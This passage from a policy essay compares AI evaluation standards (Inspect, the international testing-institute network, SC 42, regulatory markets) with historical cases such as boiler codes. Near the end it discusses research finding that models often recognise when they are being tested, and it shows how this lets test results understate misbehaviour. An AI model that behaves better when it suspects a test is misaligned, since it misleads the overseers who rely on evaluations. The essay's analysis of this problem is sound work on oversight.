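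A tester who has written an evaluation in this form can send it to a colleague abroad, who can run it on a different model without rewriting it. Each new evaluation therefore makes Inspect more useful to everyone who already has it. Other governments' testers, research groups and some AI developers have adopted Inspect, although no law or contract required them to.

Inspect has therefore become close to an interface standard. It is much less of a test-method standard, because evaluators still choose the tasks, prompt, tools and number of attempts. As with NIST's AI 800-2, two laboratories could both use Inspect and report very different scores for the same model, but anyone with the files could see why.

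Inspect's default settings may have more influence than its developers intended. It runs each task once unless the evaluator changes a setting. The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's guidance wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and changing Inspect's default might do more to make them common than a written recommendation would. But nobody outside the institute can vote on such changes or formally appeal them. Users who dislike a new version can keep the old one or maintain their own copy, but evaluators would then no longer share a single standard.

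The institute also publishes research on its methods but keeps many of its own tasks private. Others can therefore copy its approach, but they cannot repeat its tests exactly.

Britain's formal standards work mostly goes through other organisations. The British Standards Institution, a private body, represents the country in ISO and has stayed in CEN and CENELEC since Brexit. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI and took it to ETSI, which made it the basis of a technical specification the same year. The specification covers how to protect AI systems from attackers, but not how to measure a model's ability to carry out attacks. Fort pointed out in 2024 that Britain's AI Safety Institute would need a wider mandate and more staff to set standards itself.

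### Several institutes, one model

The institutes began to compare their methods in November 2024, when nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The new name refers to measurement and evaluation, which governments can work on together even if they disagree about how to regulate AI.

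In the first joint exercise, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore evaluated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its handling of several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. Meta had published the model's weights, so the testers needed no special access. But they could not be sure they were running the same system, because companies that host a model sometimes compress it to save money.

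Differences in scoring can also lead institutes to report different results for the same model. Suppose a model picks the right option on 80% of multiple-choice questions but adds an explanation to one answer in twenty. One institute's scorer accepts answers with explanations, while another's accepts only a single letter. If the explanations are spread evenly across right and wrong answers, the first institute reports 80% and the second 76%. A threshold of 78% would then restrict the model in only one of the two countries.

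The second exercise tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts, and both people and another AI model judged the answers. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, and the AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human judges. An institute that tested only in English or relied only on an automated judge could therefore have reached a different conclusion about the same model.

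In July 2025 the network turned to AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The organisers said they were more interested in how to run such tests than in the models' scores. That is sensible, because an agent may take dozens of steps on a task, and a capable model can fail if the test allows too few.

The American and British institutes had already examined the same models before release in late 2024, starting with a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To test hacking ability, the American institute used 40 published challenges and the British institute used 47, most of them private. Using different tasks gives a fuller picture of a model, since a weakness in one set may not be present in the other. But if the two scores differ, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the tasks or from how each institute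 ran them.

These exercises show which settings a standard would have to specify, much like the trial runs that laboratories do before a committee chooses a method for testing steel or water. The network has not published a common threshold, and its members are not obliged to use the same method in their own tests.

### SC 42

The ISO/IEC committee on AI, SC 42, has procedures for turning a method into an international standard. Fort counted 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024, with 31 standards published and 35 in development. Most of the early work was on vocabulary, risk management and AI in general.

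Some of SC 42's work concerns testing. The committee has published documents on how to measure the performance of classification systems, such as software that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, and on how to assess whether a neural network still works when its input changes slightly. Its newer 42119 series covers AI testing more broadly. One part explains how to apply established software testing techniques to AI, and the committee has been drafting others on red teaming and on systems that generate text from a prompt.

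The red-teaming draft is the closest to an AI safety evaluation. A general document can define terms and set out a sequence of steps, but it is unlikely to specify how many practice machines a hacking test should have, and any such figure might be out of date before the members voted. SC 42's members also have commercial priorities. China's national AI committee, also numbered SC 42, is shifting its work towards applications that bring value and profit to industry, according to SESEC (2026).

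### Fort's three models

In 2024, Fort examined how AI safety institutes could contribute to international standards and compared three groups of countries. She rated each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much technical expertise it would have.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
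|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states, namely the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration of May 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting what happens inside a model |

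She did not ask governments to choose one. For example, the small group could write a standard quickly and later submit it to SC 42. She also hoped for an "AISI effect", in which other countries would copy the institutes' standards because of their reputation.

The like-minded states have been about as quick as she expected. Their network held three joint exercises in its first nine months, whereas ISO and IEC typically revise a standard only every five years. But the network was quick at comparing methods, while her example for this group was safety thresholds, which depend on how much risk a government accepts. The members now differ more on that question. The EU made evaluation a legal duty, while the United States gave the NSA responsibility for its hacking threshold and classified it. The high rating for expertise also looks less secure for the American institute after its leadership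 changes in 2026. The best evidence for an "AISI effect" is the spread of Inspect, which is a tool and does not set a limit.

The second group no longer faces one obstacle, the lack of a Chinese institute. Fort could report only rumours that China might set one up. China now has one, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls it a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI, but adds that the association faces substantial challenges at home.

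This group has disappointed most on expertise. Fort rated it high because both countries have plenty of specialists, but a rating for the expertise present at the talks would have to be lower, since those specialists have not always taken part. An expert quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing often sent foreign ministry officials without technical knowledge of AI to the talks held under President Biden. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that, in both countries, the organisations that know most about testing models often lack authority, and those with authority cannot evaluate the models.

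Her example for China and the United States still looks well chosen. TC260 published guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents in September 2025, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, and American agencies issued their own incident practices a year later. Both sides could therefore negotiate from existing texts without revealing how they test models, and agreeing on what counts as a serious incident would be a modest start.

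China's official position suggests that it favours the third group. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said that no country could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should play the main role (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). However, SC 42 is not part of the UN, whose standards agency is the ITU. Wide membership gives a standard legitimacy only if the members also trust the procedure, and Fort notes criticism that the ITU's loose procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, which led some large American companies to leave.

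Fort rated SC 42's expertise low because its members are general standards organisations, and she warned that they might depend on industry for advice. Institutes could correct this by advising their national delegations or supplying experts to the working groups. In the United States, INCITS, a private, accredited standards committee, has begun work on standards for the most dangerous models. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join this effort, which covers risks such as cyber attacks and biological threats. INCITS also organises American participation in SC 42, so its text could become the basis of an international standard even if no government institute helped write it.

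## Whether AI evaluation standards follow the older pattern

If INCITS finishes its text, a private committee will have written an American standard for managing the most dangerous models, as is usual for standards. In several other AI cases, a government has written more of the test. The table compares the AI cases with the older ones. A dash marks a standard meant mainly to make equipment work together.

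| Case | Goal | Trigger | Wrote the test | Ran it | Set the threshold | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | Industrial advantage | Incompatible national networks | Telephone administrations | – | – | Operators' agreement |
| Orange Book | Defence | Shared computers could leak secrets | NSA's centre | NSA's centre | NSA's centre | Purchasing rule |
| Grid reliability | Energy supply | Blackout of 2003 | NERC | NERC, under FERC | NERC, with FERC's approval | Mandatory |
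| European fuel tests | Energy supply, climate | Oil use and emissions | Public authorities | Laboratories that carmakers chose | EU law | Mandatory |
| Banks' risk models | Financial stability | Crude standard weights | Basel Committee and banks | Banks | Basel Committee | Mandatory once in national law |
| NIST's AI 800-2 | Better measurement | Vague test reports | NIST | Any evaluator | Nobody | Voluntary |
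| Executive Order 14409 | Defence, infrastructure, finance | Models that can hack | NSA, Treasury, CISA | Probably the NSA | NSA's director | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | Public safety | Duties began before standards existed | Developers, under experts' rules | Developers, outside evaluators | Developers | Voluntary way to meet a binding law |
| China's GB/T 45654 | Political control, consumer protection | Public chatbots | State committee; providers write questions | Mostly providers | State committee | Hard to avoid when registering |
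| Britain's institute | Public safety | Rapid progress in AI | The institute | The institute, users of Inspect | Nobody | Voluntary |

Whether the AI cases follow the older pattern depends on whether governments have the same motives, use the same instruments, and get the same results. One of these can be true without the others. For example, defence was a motive for both the Orange Book, where one agency wrote and ran the test, and AES, where cryptographers from any country could compete.

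### The same motives?

The claim about motives is strongest in this form:

1. Governments take an unusually large part in standards only when industrial advantage, defence, financial stability or energy supply is at stake.
2. Several governments are taking an unusually large part in AI evaluation standards.
3. They must therefore be pursuing at least one of these four goals.

Executive Order 14409 fits the older pattern well, since its three lead agencies are responsible for defence, finance and infrastructure. The EU's rules fit less well. A model that helps someone make a weapon could be called a defence matter, but software that wrongly refuses people loans is hard to describe that way. The argument's weak point is the word "only" in the first premise, because the list omits public safety, which led governments to regulate steam boilers long before anyone worried about AI.

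### Steam boilers

Boiler explosions on river steamboats led to the first federal safety regulation in the United States. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study the causes. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. After the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people, Congress passed a law requiring inspections.

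The law gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income from the work was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that inspections were often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent. In 1852 Congress set up a government inspection service, whose inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure.

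Langlois and colleagues compared steamboat explosions with the distance people travelled. They found that steamboats had been getting safer well before regulation, and that the 1838 law had no measurable effect but the 1852 law did. By their figures, explosions from 1853 to 1860 averaged a little over 60% below what the earlier trend implied, though something else may have changed at the same time. They suggest that government research may have done more for safety than either law.

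Factory boilers remained a problem. The United States had 159 boiler explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the following decade, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private association. With about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890, roughly one in 500 was exploding each year. A boiler insurer in Hartford had already developed voluntary standards in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them the next year, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

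On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. According to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018), the roof and four floors collapsed, trapping workers in the burning wreckage. ASME puts the death toll at 58. After another shoe factory explosion in Lynn in 1906, the governor demanded prompt action in his inaugural address. The Massachusetts General Court passed *An Act Relative to the Operation and Inspection of Steam Boilers* (1908), and Ohio drew up its own boiler laws in 1911.

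ASME says that it assembled the five-person board that drafted the first Massachusetts boiler rules and that the legislature endorsed them, but it is not entirely clear who wrote them. One of the rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch.

State rules made boilers safer for buyers, but the differences between states made them harder to sell. One industry official described a boiler with 22 stamps on it, one for each state's standard. ASME began work on a common code in 1911 at the suggestion of its president, who also ran a boiler company. According to ASME, a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee. The other members included two manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. Some manufacturers objected to limits on pressure, and one accused ASME of spreading propaganda for state control.

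ASME published its boiler code in 1915, and 49 of the 50 states eventually wrote parts of it into law. In 1919, state inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose founder described the board as in effect the code committee's "enforcement body". Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules*, a state board can still write its own rules or adopt those of a recognised engineering organisation. Both kinds have the force of law once the state has filed them.

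The states thus got involved because of safety, and the confusion they created gave manufacturers a reason to want a national code. The first premise is therefore false as stated. Adding public safety as a fifth goal makes the claim cover most of the AI cases, but also makes it much less informative, because safety is at stake in almost everything people make.

Regulators acted on steamboats, factory boilers and the power grid after people had died or lost power, but governments began testing AI models before any comparable disaster. This suggests that they were responding to forecasts.

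### When governments stayed out

Britain had the same problem with boilers and did much less about it. In the 1860s, 483 recorded explosions killed 710 people. Between 1863 and 1868, boilers killed 390 people, more than the 244 passengers killed on the railways. Yet Parliament did not require inspections of factory boilers. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes how the Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility. Associations of boiler owners and insurers offered private inspections, which probably delayed government action further. An act of 1882 only set up official inquiries into explosions, and by then deaths had already peaked.

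Bartrip cites a complaint that historians concentrate on successful reforms and neglect the failures. Any list of famous standards has the same selection problem. Suppose ten well-known interventions all served one of the four goals. Governments intervened half the time if those goals were at stake on 20 occasions, but only 1% of the time if they were at stake on 1,000. The list would be the same in both cases, so readers cannot infer from it how likely a government is to act.

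A related mistake is to define the goals by the outcome. Historians once argued that Victorian governments stepped in when conditions became "intolerable". Bartrip points out that this claim can't be tested, because one can always say that any conditions the government left alone must have been tolerable. People could defend the four goals in the same circular way, by deciding afterwards that financial stability was at stake whenever a regulator acted.

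The cases of government restraint are therefore valuable. FERC declined to impose smart-grid standards although energy supply was at stake, and the United States chose no national standard for digital mobile networks. Even a disaster may not prompt government action. More than 1,500 people died when boilers exploded on the steamship *Sultana* in 1865, but ASME says the country was preoccupied with rebuilding after the Civil War and cared little about a full investigation.

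The international network of AI testing institutes began with nine countries and the EU. Most governments have no part in writing the tests, even though a dangerous model could harm their citizens. Their absence is not surprising, since many have no leading developers to test, but it suggests that having an AI industry, or hoping to have one, may explain government involvement better than the safety goal alone.

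### The same instruments?

Grid reliability, accounting and the boiler code suggest a prediction about the instruments governments will choose:

1. When private bodies know a technology better than officials do, governments let them write the tests and keep the power to approve or enforce them.
2. AI developers know their models better than officials do.
3. Governments will therefore leave AI evaluation standards to private bodies, and keep the power to approve or enforce them.

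Hadfield and Clark (2026) find in *Regulatory Markets* that almost all government efforts to regulate AI have turned to standards organisations outside government. The EU takes this approach to high-risk systems, and a private committee wrote EN 18286. But NIST writes its own guidance, the NSA helps write a classified test, and a Chinese state committee wrote GB/T 45654.

One explanation for governments' role in drafting these standards is that the industry has no settled practice for a committee to write down. ASME published a method for testing boilers in 1884, three decades before its boiler code, and the code's drafters could also use the insurer's standards. AI laboratories still disagree about basic matters such as how many attempts to allow a model. NIST's "zero drafts" support this explanation, because NIST writes them for committees to take over. If this explanation is right, governments'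 share of the drafting should fall as laboratories' methods converge. OSI illustrates the risk of leaving the drafting to committees before then, since its committees wrote standards well before there were enough working products.

Another explanation for government involvement is that officials have secret knowledge. This fits the NSA, which may know of software flaws that nobody else has found, but not NIST or Inspect, whose methods anyone can read. Secrecy is also a better reason to keep a test closed than to have officials write it, since the government could give security clearances to outside specialists.

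The third possible explanation is developers' conflicts of interest. But boiler manufacturers had conflicts too, and they still sat on the code committee. The difference may be that an insurance engineer sat on it with them. Insurers had to pay when boilers exploded, so they knew enough to write a strict rule and had a financial reason to want one. An AI committee member in that position is hard to find, because no insurer yet covers most of the damage a dangerous model might do. But conflicts of interest cannot explain the EU's Code of Practice, because it lets developers set their own thresholds, which is the role in which a conflict matters most.

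National habit accounts for more of the cases than any of these explanations. China's industry ministry organised the drafting of WAPI, the NSA wrote the Orange Book, and the EU has left technical details to standards bodies since 1985. Each has taken much the same approach to AI as it took before. NIST is a partial exception, because American law favours private standards, but the lack of settled practice explains its role fairly well. The goal seems to influence whether a government takes part more than how it does so.

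### The same results?

The results of the older cases varied a lot, but some of their problems recurred. The argument that AI tests will have the same problems is as follows:

1. Companies that knew a test in advance often improved their results faster than the product, and slow tests fell behind the technology.
2. AI safety evaluations are subject to the same pressures.
3. AI evaluation standards will therefore improve scores more than safety, and will often be out of date.

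Critics of this comparison could say that it is too optimistic, because AI has difficulties that cars, boilers and computers did not.

AI tests can become too easy before a standards committee replaces them. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best score on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Scores on the science questions in GPQA rose by 48.9 percentage points in a year. If a test distinguishes safe from dangerous models for 15 months and a committee takes the usual five years to replace it, the test is useful for only a quarter of that time.

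A standard can specify how to choose, run and score test tasks without containing the tasks themselves, and let someone else replace them whenever models get too good at them. China's standard already relies on monthly updates to its question bank. ASME does something similar with "code cases", which permit materials and construction methods that its existing rules don't cover.

However, new tasks can change the threshold by accident. If a model breaks into 50% of the old practice machines and 60% of the new ones, the new set may be easier. Testers could correct for this by running several models on both sets and estimating the difficulty of each task, as NIST does with its statistical models. The law is harder to keep current. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *Power Boilers* adopts the 2019 edition of ASME's code, although ASME has published newer ones. A delay of several years may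 be acceptable for boilers, but an AI test that old would probably be useless.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often. Both findings concern older models, and better ones may recognise tests more easily.

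A test can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 tasks. The model recognises 800 of them as tests and behaves well on all of those, but misbehaves on ten of the other 200, or 5%. The tester reports a misbehaviour rate of 1%, but the rate would be close to 5% in ordinary use, where the model rarely suspects a test.

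Volkswagen's software also recognised when a car was being tested, so this problem is not entirely new. One remedy for cars is independent testing on the road. The equivalent for AI is to compare how models behave in real use with their test results, though waiting for real use is too risky for the most dangerous abilities. Testers can also build tasks from real conversations or look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. Engineers had to write Volkswagen's software, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so investigators may find no instructions and no one to blame.

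The American and British institutes see unreleased models because developers agree to show them. Boiler inspectors in Victorian Britain also relied on owners' cooperation, whereas car testers can buy a car and put it on rollers. Many boiler owners would not stop work for a full examination, so the insurer either cancelled the policy or inspected only the outside of the boiler. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could refuse to renew the policy but could not shut the boiler down. By one estimate, private inspectors covered fewer than a fifth of Britain's boilers in 1870, and the owners who paid for inspections were apparently already the more careful ones.

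The reply is that access depends on the law, not the technology. The US steamboat law of 1852 gave inspectors broad powers to order changes. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself and fine their developers. These powers are useful only if officials have the skill to use them. Still, the comparison with boilers suggests that voluntary access is an early stage of regulation, and that the developers who most need inspecting may be the least willing to agree to it.

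The comparison is still useful despite these difficulties. AI tests quickly go out of date and models may recognise them, which are reasons to expect worse results than in the older cases, at least until testers find better methods. The need for permission is a familiar problem that already has a known solution.

### Who should write the standards?

Fort argues that government institutes should have a larger role. They employ technical experts, have the credibility of a public body and can bring companies and researchers together. They also don't depend on selling standards, so they can publish them for free.

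The strongest objection is that a government can silence or misuse its own experts, as the Trump administration did when it stopped NIST's centre from publishing its model assessments. Giving the centre a legal basis would make interference harder, and the outside assessors that the Federation of American Scientists proposes could catch errors in the NSA's test. Neither remedy helps much if the government wants a lenient test and appoints people who agree.

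Supporters of industry committees can point to the boiler code. More than 800 volunteers help maintain it, and their knowledge ranges from metallurgy to chemistry. No AI institute has that many experts. But Hadfield and Clark object that many AI decisions are about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation. They say that leaving these decisions to an industry body creates a "democratic deficit".

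Massachusetts deals with this by having a public board adopt the private code. A state official chairs the board, and the other members are an operating engineer and one representative each for users, manufacturers and insurers, according to the Massachusetts General Court's *Board of boiler rules*. This gives a public body the final decision, but perhaps not much influence over the details. The 2001 edition of the code was more than 16,000 pages long, and five people can hardly check it all.

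Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets instead. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and can choose which one.
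4. The government audits the regulators and can set rules to keep them honest and competing with each other.

A private regulator for banks might, for example, build software that automatically samples transactions and checks how a bank's AI performs. Competition would reward regulators for finding cheaper and better methods, while elected governments would still set the goals. A regulator could hold licences in several countries. California's SB 813 proposed a related idea, private certification of models. Hadfield and Clark do not think regulatory markets would suit every case. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer of such regulators.

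The most serious objection is that companies would choose lenient regulators. Under the 1838 law, steamboat owners paid their inspectors, and the inspections were often worthless. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would audit the regulators, a check the 1838 law lacked. Audits work well for frequent problems such as fraud, because officials can count the cases, but they work badly for rare disasters. Suppose one regulator approves models with a 1% annual chance of disaster, and a stricter one approves models with a 0.1% chance. The chance of five years without a disaster is about 95% for the first and 99.5% for the second, so the two will most likely have identical records.

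The government could instead test some of the models the regulators had approved, using tasks the regulators had never seen. The scheme aims to reduce the government's need for its own technical experts, but this testing would still require some, though fewer than testing every model would.
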